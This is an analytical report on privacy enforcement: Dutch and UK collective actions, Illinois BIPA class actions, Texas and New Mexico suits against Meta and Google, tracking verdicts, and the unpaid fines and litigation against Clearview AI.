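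The Netherlands has the most powerful system on paper. Since January 2020, a foundation can claim damages for everyone in the affected group, and Dutch residents are included unless they opt out. But the courts first examine whether the foundation is fit to represent the group, which can take years. The Privacy Collective sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce in August 2020 over advertising profiles. The Amsterdam District Court dismissed the case in December 2021 because the foundation had shown public support only through clicks on a button on its website. The appeal court revived the case in June 2024, almost four years after it began.

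The Dutch system may also be incompatible with the GDPR. Article 80 lets a non-profit body claim compensation for people who have authorised it to do so. It also lets countries allow such bodies to act without authorisation, but that provision does not mention compensation. In a case against Amazon, the Rotterdam court asked the Court of Justice in 2025 whether a foundation can claim damages for people who never authorised it. If the answer is no, Dutch claimants will have to sign up as Germans do, and participation will probably fall to German levels.

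### The United Kingdom after *Lloyd v Google*

Richard Lloyd, a former director of the British consumer group Which?, sued Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users and lost. Google had tracked them through the Safari browser in 2011 and 2012 without their consent. Lloyd used an old procedure that lets one person represent everyone with the same interest in a claim, and a litigation funder financed the case. He suggested damages of £750 each, about £3 billion in total.

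The Supreme Court rejected the claim in November 2021. Under the law that applied at the time, each person had to prove financial damage or distress, and loss of control over their data was not enough. Google had also tracked some users far more than others, so awarding everyone the same sum was not justified without evidence about each of them. The judges suggested that Lloyd could first seek a ruling that Google had broken the law, and that individuals could then claim damages. But the first stage would bring in no money, so funders would be unlikely to pay for it.

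Lawyers then tried a different legal basis. Andrew Prismall sued Google and its AI company DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million patients. A London hospital trust had passed the patients' records to DeepMind for a kidney app. The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in December 2024 because a judge would have to examine patients' individual circumstances before finding that all of them had a claim.

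Individuals have fared better since then. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator had posted police officers' annual statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that English law, like EU law, has no threshold of seriousness for data protection claims. The officers did not have to prove that anyone had opened the envelopes, but their fear of misuse had to be well founded. The ruling makes individual claims easier to win, but it does not make them easier to combine.

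People can still join a group action one by one. British Airways, which the regulator fined £20 million over a data breach, settled with more than 16,000 customers in 2021 for an undisclosed sum. The breach affected roughly 430,000 people, so about 4% took part. That is a much larger share than in the German Facebook case, perhaps because the British Airways breach exposed payment card details and law firms advertised heavily.

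Some lawyers now treat privacy as a competition problem, because the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal allows opt-out claims. In February 2024 it let the academic Liza Lovdahl Gormsen proceed against Meta on behalf of more than 40 million Facebook users. She argues that Meta abused its dominance by making people hand over their data to use the service. Claims like hers work only against dominant companies, so they are little use against a small surveillance firm. Funding is also uncertain. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that many agreements paying the funder a percentage of damages were unenforceable, and in December 2025 the government said it would legislate to reverse the ruling.

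### Do easy damages encourage abusive claims?

Companies object that paying people for minor harm invites them to look for breaches, or to create them, and this has happened in Germany. In 2022 a Munich court ordered a website operator to pay €100 to a visitor whose IP address the site had sent to Google by loading Google's fonts. Lawyers then sent letters to large numbers of small German websites, demanding about €170 each, and Berlin prosecutors searched the premises of a lawyer and his client on suspicion of fraud. The prosecutors believed that software had visited the websites automatically, so nobody had been harmed.

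In *Brillen Rottler*, a family-run optician in Germany made a similar accusation against a man in Austria. He had signed up for its newsletter, asked 13 days later to see the data it held on him, and demanded €1,000 when it refused. The optician said he did this systematically. CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR* calls such claimants "GDPR hoppers".

The Court of Justice gave companies two defences. They can refuse even a first request for data if they prove that the person made it only to create grounds for compensation. Evidence that the person has sent many similar requests to other companies counts, but only if other evidence supports it. Also, if someone hands over data in order to provoke a breach, their own conduct breaks the causal link and they receive no compensation. The court did not bring back a minimum level of harm for compensation, which would have stopped abusive claims along with many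 honest ones.

AI may make the problem worse. DataAgenda reports that complaints to the data protection authority in Lower Saxony rose by about 70% in 2025, to 4,022, partly because people use chatbots to draft them. Some complaints cite court cases that do not exist. Chatbots could also help more victims claim. If they raised the share who do from 0.2% to a few per cent, compensation of €1,500 a person would make tracking expensive. The courts would then need a quick way to handle identical claims, which the collective procedures were supposed to provide.

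The new defences are unlikely to help companies that track people or scrape their photographs. Someone whose photograph was scraped into a database did not submit it in order to sue.

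## Do US class actions and state lawsuits deter more than European fines?

American lawsuits have cost the big platforms far more per person affected than European fines have, and the companies have mostly paid what they agreed to. The threat of lawsuits has also kept some face-recognition products out of Illinois and Texas. Lawsuits over other kinds of tracking have changed company practices less, because many depend on whether the company misled its users, and a company can fix that by rewriting its privacy notice.

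### What BIPA requires

The Illinois law covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the iris or retina, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, which it may not sell. The law does not apply to public bodies, their contractors or most banks.

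A winning plaintiff can recover statutory damages of $1,000, or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional violation, plus lawyers' fees, and can ask for an injunction. No regulator has to take up the case, so a staff shortage at an authority cannot reduce p, the chance that the company pays.

### How the claims grew and shrank

Few people used the law until 2015. Companies argued that only people who had suffered actual harm could sue, but the Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* in January 2019. An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without his mother's written consent. The court held that the violation alone entitled him to sue. Under the GDPR he would have had to prove damage.

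In *Cothron v. White Castle* (February 2023), the same court held that a company breaks the law again each time it scans the same person. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had workers scan a finger to see their pay records. It estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The judges replied that trial courts could award less and asked lawmakers to review the issue. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million, close to $1,000 per worker.

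In August 2024, Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) so that a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit holds that BIPA amendment applies retroactively*. Lower federal courts had refused to apply the change to older cases, but on April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, unanimously reversed them in *Clay v. Union Pacific* (DLA Piper, *Seventh Circuit holds BIPA's 2024 damages amendment applies retroactively*, 2026). The ruling does not bind Illinois state courts, but experts expect it to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

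The change mainly helps employers, whose workers may scan a finger several times a day. It matters much less to a platform with millions of users, because even one violation per person adds up to billions of dollars.

### What the settlements paid

The four best-known settlements with platforms came before the amendment:

| Company | Settlement | Lawsuit filed | Settlement approved | Payment per Illinois claimant |
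|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $650 million | 2015 | 2021 | About $397 |
| Google (Google Photos) | $100 million | 2016 | 2022 | About $95 |
| TikTok | $92 million | 2019 | 2022 | About $167 |
| Snap | $35 million | 2022 | 2022 | $58 to $117 (forecast) |

TikTok's settlement also covered other privacy claims by users across the country, who received about $28 each.

The Facebook case concerned Tag Suggestions, which compared faces in uploaded photographs with stored face templates and proposed names. The judge refused to approve the company's first offer of $550 million. The lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15% of the final sum. Lawyers in the TikTok case received about a third.

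About 22% of the 6.9 million people in the Facebook class filed claims, almost a hundred times the participation rate in the German case over Facebook's data leak. Fewer than 2% of the class filed claims in TikTok's settlement. If a settlement fixes the total in advance, a low claim rate does little to reduce what the company pays, because each claimant gets a larger share. In Germany, Facebook pays only for the people who sign up. This difference in how the total is set probably matters more for deterrence than the size of each award.

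Settlements are still far below what the law allows. At the minimum of $1,000 per person, the class suing Facebook could have claimed $6.9 billion, and the company paid about 9% of that. Its lawyers could also have argued that the violation was not negligent, in which case Facebook would have owed nothing.

### Apple's photo app

The largest pending claim under BIPA is against Apple. Its Photos app, which users cannot uninstall, detects faces and converts each one into a "faceprint" of 128 numbers to group pictures of the same person. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that nobody disputes that Apple neither obtained written consent from Illinois users nor published a schedule for destroying the data. Apple says it did not need to, because the numbers are not biometric data under the law and it does not possess them.

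In a lawsuit over face scans in Apple's Photos app, a federal judge certified three classes on June 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). The Seventh Circuit declined to hear Apple's appeal at the end of July. The classes could include 6.5 million people, who could claim between $6.5 billion and $32.5 billion in total, according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026).

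On September 30 the judge refused to end the case before trial. Apple encrypts the faceprints it copies to its servers and says it cannot read them, but she held that it can still control data it is able to lock, move or delete. She dropped one of the three classes, whose claims rested only on cropped photographs. A trial must decide whether faceprints are scans of face geometry, whether they can identify someone, and whether Apple controls those that stay on people's devices.

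If Apple settled at the same fraction of the minimum as Facebook, it would pay about $610 million, or 0.15% of its 2025 revenue. That would be a larger share of revenue than Google's Irish location fine, but Apple could easily treat it as a cost of doing business. Apple kept the feature running in Illinois without written consent after Facebook agreed to pay $650 million. It evidently thought the law did not apply to its design, or that the risk was worth taking.

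### Texas and New Mexico

Texas has had its own biometric law since 2009. A company that captures someone's face geometry, fingerprint or voiceprint for a commercial purpose must inform the person and get consent, and each violation can cost up to $25,000. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and for 13 years none did. The first case, in February 2022, was against Meta over Tag Suggestions. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years to settle it.

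Google followed in May 2025 with a $1.375 billion settlement. Texas had accused it of collecting voiceprints and face geometry, tracking users' locations and misleading people about private browsing. Google said the claims concerned policies it had changed long ago, and the settlement did not require new changes to its products.

The money went to the state, and the users received nothing. The state also paid outside lawyers. One firm, Norton Rose, had a fee of $156 million in the Google case, according to a Reuters headline that appears alongside *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (Scarcella, 2026).

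These settlements can be compared with European fines by dividing each by the population of the state or of the EU:

| Case | Amount | Share of previous year's revenue | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Illinois class action, 2021 | $650 million | 0.8% | $51 |
| Meta, Texas, 2024 | $1.4 billion | 1.0% | $45 |
| Google, Texas, 2025 | $1.375 billion | 0.4% | $43 |
| Meta, Irish fine, 2023 (under appeal in April 2026) | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | €2.70 |
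| Google, Irish fine, 2026 (not yet confirmed) | €403 million | 0.11% | €0.90 |

Meta's payment to Texas was about the same share of its revenue as its largest European fine, although Texas has about 7% of the EU's population. If every American state had won as much per person, Meta would have owed about $15 billion. The comparison is rough because the breaches differ, but a per-person gap of more than fifteen times is too large to be due to that difference alone.

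New Mexico has gone much further. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users on matters including privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and counted 43,899,720 violations of the state's consumer law. At the maximum of $5,000 each, that came to $219 billion. On October 21 the judge reduced the total to $25 billion (Hendricks 2026, *No corporation is too powerful*).

The judgment equals about 12% of Meta's 2025 revenue, three times the maximum the GDPR allows for a fine, and it grows by 15% a year while unpaid. Unlike in Ireland, Meta would therefore lose money by delaying payment unless it expected the court to cut the judgment.

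Meta probably expects its $25 billion New Mexico penalty to be reduced. Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues* reports that the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta argued that no harm was proven and proposed $345 million to $3.45 billion. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report that legal experts said the company had a strong case for a reduction. The top of Meta's proposed range would still exceed its settlement with Texas, which has about 15 times as many people as New Mexico.

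### Two verdicts over tracking

Two federal juries in San Francisco found against platforms in 2025 over tracking that did not involve biometric data. The first case, *Rodriguez v. Google*, concerned people who had switched off part of Web & App Activity, one of the settings in the Irish location case. Google kept collecting data from their use of other companies' apps, without linking it to their accounts. In an internal email, a Google employee had called the wording of the company's disclosures "very deceptive."

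In September 2025 the jury awarded $425.7 million, about $4 for each of 98 million devices, according to Fortune's *Google hit with $425.7 million verdict for spying on users' smartphones* (2025). The plaintiffs had asked for $31 billion. They then asked the judge to order Google to also hand over $2.36 billion in profits, stop the collection, and destroy the data and any models built with it, as the Federal Trade Commission has ordered in other cases.

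The judge refused all of it in January 2026. In *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the violation was misleading people about the collection, and that the collection itself was lawful. After the trial, Google had added a sentence to its settings page saying that it can collect data not associated with a user's account regardless of the settings. The judge considered this enough and noted that the change cost Google almost nothing. Google can therefore keep collecting the data from people who have switched the setting off.

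The gain, G, is hard to measure, as the argument over profits shows. The plaintiffs' expert started with Google's revenue from the relevant advertising products and counted the part that Google attributed to "conversions", such as a user installing an app after seeing an advert. Google's expert replied that advertisers had spent that money before any conversion happened. The data earned Google money only indirectly, by showing advertisers that their adverts worked and so persuading them to buy more.

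The judge agreed that the plaintiffs should have compared what advertisers spent with what they would have spent without the data. The verdict took about 18% of Google's profit if the plaintiffs' estimate was right anyway, and all of it if the jury was right that Google earned less than $425 million. MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026) reports that in August the judge also refused both sides' requests to overturn the outcome.

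The second case concerned Flo, an app that women use to record their periods and pregnancies. Code from Meta and Google in the app passed on some of what users entered. In August 2025 a jury found Meta liable under California's wiretapping law, which provides for damages of $5,000 per person without proof of loss. The judge upheld the verdict the next month. The class could include about 1.6 million people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025), which would put damages at about $8 billion. At a hearing, the judge signalled that he favoured the users' plan for calculating damages, but he did not rule on it then. Meta intends to appeal.

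The other defendants settled. Google agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and the analytics company Flurry $3.5 million, according to HIPAA Journal. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that the judge said in October 2026 that he would approve the deals, but cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5% because they were "taking money out of consumers' pockets". Google's payment is tiny next to what Meta may have to pay, which gives companies a reason to settle early. Early settlement also means that most companies never face the full statutory damages.

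### Did companies change what they do?

Facebook made the largest change. In November 2021, nine months after the judge approved the Illinois settlement, it announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. The settlement had required it to delete only the templates of Illinois class members who did not consent again.

The lawsuit was one of several pressures on Facebook before it removed face recognition in 2021. The company cited public concern and the lack of clear rules. A 2019 Federal Trade Commission order had required it to get consent before using face recognition in new ways, and a former employee had just leaked thousands of internal documents. Facebook had already removed the feature in Europe in 2012, when it deleted European users' templates after an audit by the Irish regulator, which did not fine it. The $650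 million settlement probably contributed to the 2021 decision, but the European episode suggests that a regulator can get the same result for much less money.

Products and features that companies withhold only in certain places are better evidence, because the company and the technology are the same and only the law differs. Google's Nest cameras can recognise familiar faces, but not in Illinois. Amazon added a similar feature to its Ring doorbells in December 2025, but not in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which restricts private face recognition. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises its owners, in Illinois. The Illinois law is almost impossible to obey with a doorbell, since the owner would need a written release from every visitor.

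When Meta began testing face recognition in October 2024 to catch adverts that misuse celebrities' faces, it left out Illinois, Texas, the EU and Britain. Private individuals cannot sue under Texas's biometric law, so the threat of a state lawsuit seems to be enough to deter a company. European regulators can have the same effect. Meta had not paid a European fine over face recognition, but it needed to satisfy the regulators in the EU and Britain before it could launch there. It started the service in both places the following year.

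Some of this caution goes beyond what the law is meant to prevent. In May 2022 Meta switched off some camera filters and avatars in Illinois and Texas, although it insisted they did not use face recognition. The effect also stops at the state border, so a Ring doorbell in Indiana can still scan a visitor from Chicago. These examples don't show how the average company responds. Researchers could study that by comparing how many shops and employers used face recognition in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after the *Rosenbach* ruling.

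Changes after tracking cases have been smaller. Google settled a lawsuit over its Incognito browsing mode in 2024 by deleting data and changing its policies, without paying the class anything, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*. The settlement did more to address data already collected than the $425.7 million verdict against Google did.

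### What keeps people from suing

Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court confirmed that a violation of a statute does not always count as one. A federal judge had already dismissed the Google Photos case on this ground in 2018. The plaintiffs continued in an Illinois state court, where *Rosenbach* applied, and obtained the $100 million settlement. In Illinois the federal rule mostly affects which court hears a case, but in states without a similar statute it can end the case.

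Arbitration clauses are a bigger obstacle for a company's own customers. About 50,000 people filed individual claims against Samsung under its arbitration clause over face recognition in its Gallery app. Samsung refused to pay its share of the fees, more than $4 million for roughly the first 35,000 claims, and in 2024 the Seventh Circuit declined to make it pay.

Plaintiffs must also show that the company holds the data. In 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a proposed class action against Samsung over the same app. The users said that Samsung controlled the feature and that they could not turn it off, but the court held that BIPA does not cover face templates that stay on users' phones (Mayer Brown, *Seventh Circuit holds that BIPA does not reach biometric data that remains*, 2026). An Illinois appeals court had earlier reached a similar result for unlocking an iPhone with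 a face or fingerprint (Biometric Update, *Apple wins US biometric privacy case on appeal*). Apple's photo case survived in part because Apple also copies faceprints to its own servers.

This limit rewards a safer design, because a company that keeps templates on the phone cannot search them centrally, sell them or lose them all in one breach. But it does not protect the people in somebody else's photographs, who never chose the phone or its settings.

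Arbitration clauses and on-device storage do little to protect a company that scrapes photographs into its own database. The obstacle to collecting damages from such a company is its limited ability to pay, as in the class action against Clearview AI.

### Are the damages out of proportion to the harm?

Companies argue that these laws punish them for paperwork failures. An employer can owe $1,000 to each worker who willingly uses a fingerprint clock without having signed a form, even if nobody misuses the data. Meta told the New Mexico judge that a $40 billion penalty would make legitimate businesses "flee New Mexico in droves", according to MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026). The $25 billion judgment equals nearly $12,000 per state resident, which is hard to relate to any harm residents suffered from misleading statements on Facebook.

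The objection is weaker against BIPA's basic $1,000 award, which Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier could justify. If losing control of a face template does about $100 of harm, close to the German figure for a leaked phone number, and one breach in ten leads to payment, the multiplier gives an award of $1,000. A stolen template can also do harm for longer, because people can change a phone number but not their face. The $5,000 rate is harder to justify this way unless the company hides the breach or the chance of payment is very low.

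Judges already have ways to reduce excessive totals. In the first BIPA case to reach a jury, the railway company BNSF lost and the judge awarded $5,000 for each of 45,600 drivers, a total of $228 million. He later set the award aside because the law allows damages but doesn't require them, and BNSF settled for $75 million. In 2022 a federal appeal court considering a $925 million award over unwanted phone calls ruled that total statutory damages can be unconstitutional when they are wholly out of proportion to the offence.

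This flexibility protects companies from ruin, but it also makes F, the penalty, hard to predict. A company planning a new face-recognition feature cannot know whether it risks $100 or $5,000 per person. A cautious company will not offer the feature in Illinois, as Amazon decided for its doorbells. A company confident in its lawyers may launch there anyway, and Apple's trial will test that choice.

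## What have fines and lawsuits done to Clearview AI?

Fines and lawsuits have pushed Clearview AI out of the private market and out of several countries, but the company still scrapes photographs and its database keeps growing. It has ignored about €100 million in European fines, according to noyb. In the United States, where it has its money and most of its customers, it agreed to settle a class action by giving the victims a share of the company, but an appeal court threw out that settlement in July 2026.

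### How the product works and who buys it

The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a British ruling, describes how Clearview builds its database of faces. Crawlers, programs that move automatically from one web page to the next, copy photographs from public pages but not from those protected by passwords or privacy settings. They also copy the page's address, any caption and, on social media, the profile's name and text. Many websites use a file to tell crawlers to stay out. Clearview's own crawlers obey it, but its contractors' crawlers do not. In 2022 the database was growing by an estimated 75 million images a day.

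The software discards pictures without a face and computes a face template for each remaining picture. It stores similar templates close together to speed up searches. Each search returns up to 120 pictures of similar faces. A green or amber circle shows how close each match is, but the client, such as a detective, has to decide whether it is the same person. The client can also set an alert for new matches. The results can reveal someone's job, friends and home town, and whether the police have ever arrested them.

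Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. The American class action names the department store Macy's as a defendant, and noyb says Walmart and Bank of America also used the service. The plaintiffs allege that Clearview also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. Biometric Update reported that the company had about $16 million in annual recurring revenue in 2024 and was not yet profitable.

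### About €100 million in unpaid fines

In May 2021, noyb, Privacy International and other groups filed complaints against Clearview in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom, according to Fortune (2021). The Netherlands later opened its own case. The authorities all found against the company:

| Authority | Announced | Penalty | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete |
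| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting and delete |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million | None; the penalty was for ignoring the 2022 order |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders, with penalties of up to €5.1 million |

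The EU fines total €95.7 million, or just over €100 million with the maximum Dutch penalties for disobeying the orders. That is more than six times Clearview's 2024 revenue, whereas Meta's largest GDPR fine was about four days of its revenue. The authorities did not give Clearview the large reductions that small firms can get, and €20 million is the most the GDPR allows for a single breach by a company of its size.

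According to noyb, Clearview did not appeal any of the EU decisions. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties* reports that Clearview did not file an objection in the Netherlands, so it has lost the right to appeal there. Unlike Meta's fines in Ireland, Clearview's are final, but no authority has found a way to collect them.

Clearview says the GDPR does not apply to it. After the French fine, its chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, said the company had no clients or premises in France, Fortune (2024) reported. Clearview called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable," according to Tech Monitor. The authorities say the GDPR does apply, because it also covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU. Clearview has so far been right that the decision is unenforceable.

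According to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), the Dutch authority found that Clearview had knowingly carried on after other countries penalised it, which showed intent. This made the breach more serious, but a larger fine does not help deter violations when the chance of payment is close to zero.

Austria's data protection authority took a much narrower approach. It ordered Clearview to delete the complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU but imposed no fine or general ban, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. A noyb lawyer objected that everyone else in Austria was probably in the same position and would have to complain separately.

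### Why American courts will not collect a European fine

A European authority can seize money or property in its own country, and other EU countries can help it, but Clearview has no money or property in Europe. The authority would therefore need an American court to collect a fine, and American courts do not enforce other countries' penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall stated that rule in 1825. In 1892 the Supreme Court explained that a law counts as penal if it punishes an offence against the public, rather than giving a private person a remedy. A GDPR fine goes to the state and is meant to punish and deter, so it is a penalty under this test.

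Most American states have also put the rule into statute. New York, where Clearview has its headquarters, lets its courts recognise foreign judgments for money but excludes fines and other penalties. No treaty or other agreement between the EU and the United States overrides this, although Article 50 of the GDPR tells the European Commission and data protection authorities to develop ways of cooperating with other countries on enforcement.

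Unlike a fine, compensation is a private remedy, so a European who won damages from Clearview at home could ask a New York judge to enforce the judgment. The judge would first have to accept that the European court had authority over a company with no office or customers in that country, which Clearview would surely dispute. Nobody would pay a lawyer to try this for an award of a few hundred euros. A collective action with 100,000 claimants at €500 each would be worth €50 million, but Clearview could not pay that.

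The fines still have some effect. They make it hard for Clearview to open an office in Europe or sell there, and the Dutch authority has warned that Dutch organisations that use the service may face penalties. A European buyer, or an American one with European business, would have to consider the unpaid fines before merging with the company. But Clearview says it serves only agencies outside the EU, so it can do without the European market. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned building face databases by untargeted scraping, but a fine under that law would be just as hard to collect.

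### Criminal charges against the managers

Article 84 of the GDPR requires EU countries to set penalties for breaches that Article 83 does not cover, and these can be criminal. On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers under section 63 of the Austrian Data Protection Act. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that executives could face jail. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, said that European countries run cross-border criminal procedures even for stolen bicycles. Prosecutors have not announced any steps since.

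The offence carries up to a year in prison. It covers people who use data they obtained unlawfully, intending to enrich themselves or to harm someone's right to secrecy, when the person in the data has a legitimate interest in keeping it secret. Clearview's strongest defence would probably be that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding a photograph they put online. The prosecutors could answer that people published their photographs, not the face templates Clearview computed from them.

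A conviction would affect the managers mainly when they travel. The United States would probably not extradite them, because extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and American law has no clear equivalent. But a manager facing an arrest warrant could not safely visit Vienna, and perhaps not Paris or Rome. This threat works even though the company has no money in Europe, and Shavell saw this as the advantage of criminal liability.

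The Dutch authority has proposed fining Clearview's directors personally. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said in 2024 that directors are already liable if they know of a violation, have the power to stop it and choose not to, according to Tech Monitor. The authority said it would investigate whether this applied to Clearview's managers but has not announced a result. A personal fine would be easier to impose than a prison sentence, but it would be as hard to collect as the company's fines if the directors keep their money in the United States.

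### The British appeal

The United Kingdom is the only European country where Clearview has fought its penalty in court. From June 2019 to March 2020, it let British bodies, including the Metropolitan Police, try the service, and they ran 721 searches. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), provisionally set a fine of just over £17 million in 2021 and reduced it to £7,552,800 in May 2022. It also ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. TechSpot's *UK privacy watchdog fines Clearview £7.5 million and orders database purge* pointed out at the time that the ICO could impose more fines if Clearview disobeyed but had no other way to enforce the order.

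Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulator's decisions, and argued that the UK GDPR did not cover it. The law covers a foreign company that does not sell to people in the UK only if its use of data is related to monitoring behaviour there. In October 2023 the tribunal found that Clearview's use of data met this test, because its clients use the results to learn what people do and whom they know. But the law does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and the tribunal decided that serving foreign police and security agencies was such an activity. It therefore ruled that the regulator had no power over Clearview and overturned the fine and the order.

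The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers only activities reserved to EU countries, such as national security, and not a private company whose clients are foreign governments. It also held that "monitoring" can include automatically collecting and sorting data that someone else may later use to profile people, even if no human is watching. In *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the ICO welcomed the ruling as confirmation that companies that monitor UK residents are covered wherever they are based.

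Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three grounds, based on the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the regulator:

1. Clearview says it does not itself monitor anyone's behaviour in the UK.
2. It says its work is not "related to" the monitoring that its clients do.
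3. It says that even if its work is related to that monitoring, the law does not apply, because the work is part of a service to foreign states.

If the first ground fails, Clearview loses the appeal, because it does not claim that a government's immunity covers any monitoring Clearview does itself. If the first two grounds succeed, the law does not apply to Clearview and it wins. The third ground matters only if the judges decide that the clients do the monitoring and that Clearview's work is related to it. Privacy International argues that only governments can claim state immunity. Clearview is concerned that, without immunity, a foreign regulator could interfere with how American police investigate crimes in America.

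The court had not ruled by early December 2026. If the regulator wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was the right size. More than four years after the fine, the courts have ruled only on whether the regulator could impose it. Even if the tribunal upholds the fine, the regulator would still have to collect it from a company in New York.

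The ruling will matter more for other companies, since a foreign firm that scrapes British faces and has offices or customers in the UK cannot ignore a fine so easily. Clearview seems more worried about the deletion order, which it told the court could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Photographs rarely show where their subjects live, so Clearview could not easily delete British faces and keep the rest.

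### The settlement that ended most private sales

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois court in 2020 under BIPA. Clearview argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its use of public photographs, but in August 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the case. The two sides settled in May 2022.

The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA, which requires written consent. Clearview cannot get that consent from billions of people, so the settlement ended most private sales across the country, even though BIPA applies only in Illinois. Clearview also agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the state and local police, for five years, and to let Illinois residents opt out.

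The ACLU settlement ended a whole line of Clearview's business, which none of the European fines did. The ACLU could achieve this because Clearview was subject to an American court, which can punish a company that disobeys its orders. The ACLU also asked for a change in conduct instead of money that Clearview did not have.

### A settlement paid in company stock

Other lawyers sued for damages after the *New York Times* exposed Clearview in January 2020. A federal court in Chicago combined eleven cases into a class action covering everyone in the United States whose biometric data was in the database. At BIPA's minimum of $1,000 each, the 12.7 million residents of Illinois alone could in theory have claimed $12.7 billion. The Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI* (2026) describes how the lawyers tried to collect from a company with very little money.

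The first settlement talks failed in 2022 because Clearview could not make a large payment. The mediator, the retired judge Wayne Andersen, said the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. In 2023 the two sides agreed that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, to be paid out when the company went public, merged or was sold. The lawyers valued Clearview at $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million.

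The settlement master, a retired judge, could also sell the stake to an investor or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the court's final approval in March 2025. If revenue stayed at $16 million a year, the revenue option would bring in about $7 million, a small fraction of the advertised value. Average revenue would have to rise sevenfold for the payment to match that value.

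The class was so large that each person would have received little from either sum. Under the settlement, Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. If all 340 million Americans were in the database and claimed, $51.75 million would give someone in Illinois about 71 cents and someone in Texas about 7 cents, before lawyers' fees. If only one in fifty claimed, those payments would be about $36 and $3.60.

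The settlement placed no new limits on Clearview's business. None of the eight people who originally represented the class agreed to it. According to the lead lawyers, the representatives' own attorneys variously wanted an order changing Clearview's conduct, a trial even if it bankrupted the company, or a case against Clearview's customers. Suing customers had some merit, because a company like Macy's can pay and would think harder before buying such a product again. The lead lawyers replaced all eight representatives with four new ones, who accepted the deal.

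### Why the appeal court rejected it

Two class members, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed, and the Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement on procedural grounds on 13 July 2026. Every new representative lived in one of the four favoured states, so nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share. The total was fixed, so each extra share for Illinois residents left less for everyone else. The judges thought a difference between states could well be fair, since Illinois residents have the strongest claims, but they could not tell whether ten to one was the right ratio without separate representation for the people getting one share.

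The court accepted that the settlement placed no limits on Clearview. It reasoned that the ACLU settlement had already restricted private sales, that the claims of people outside Illinois were speculative, and that Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model without a trial, which could have used up Clearview's money before the victims got anything. The judges also accepted payment in stock, despite its uncertain value, because the likely alternative was bankruptcy, in which the victims might have received little or nothing.

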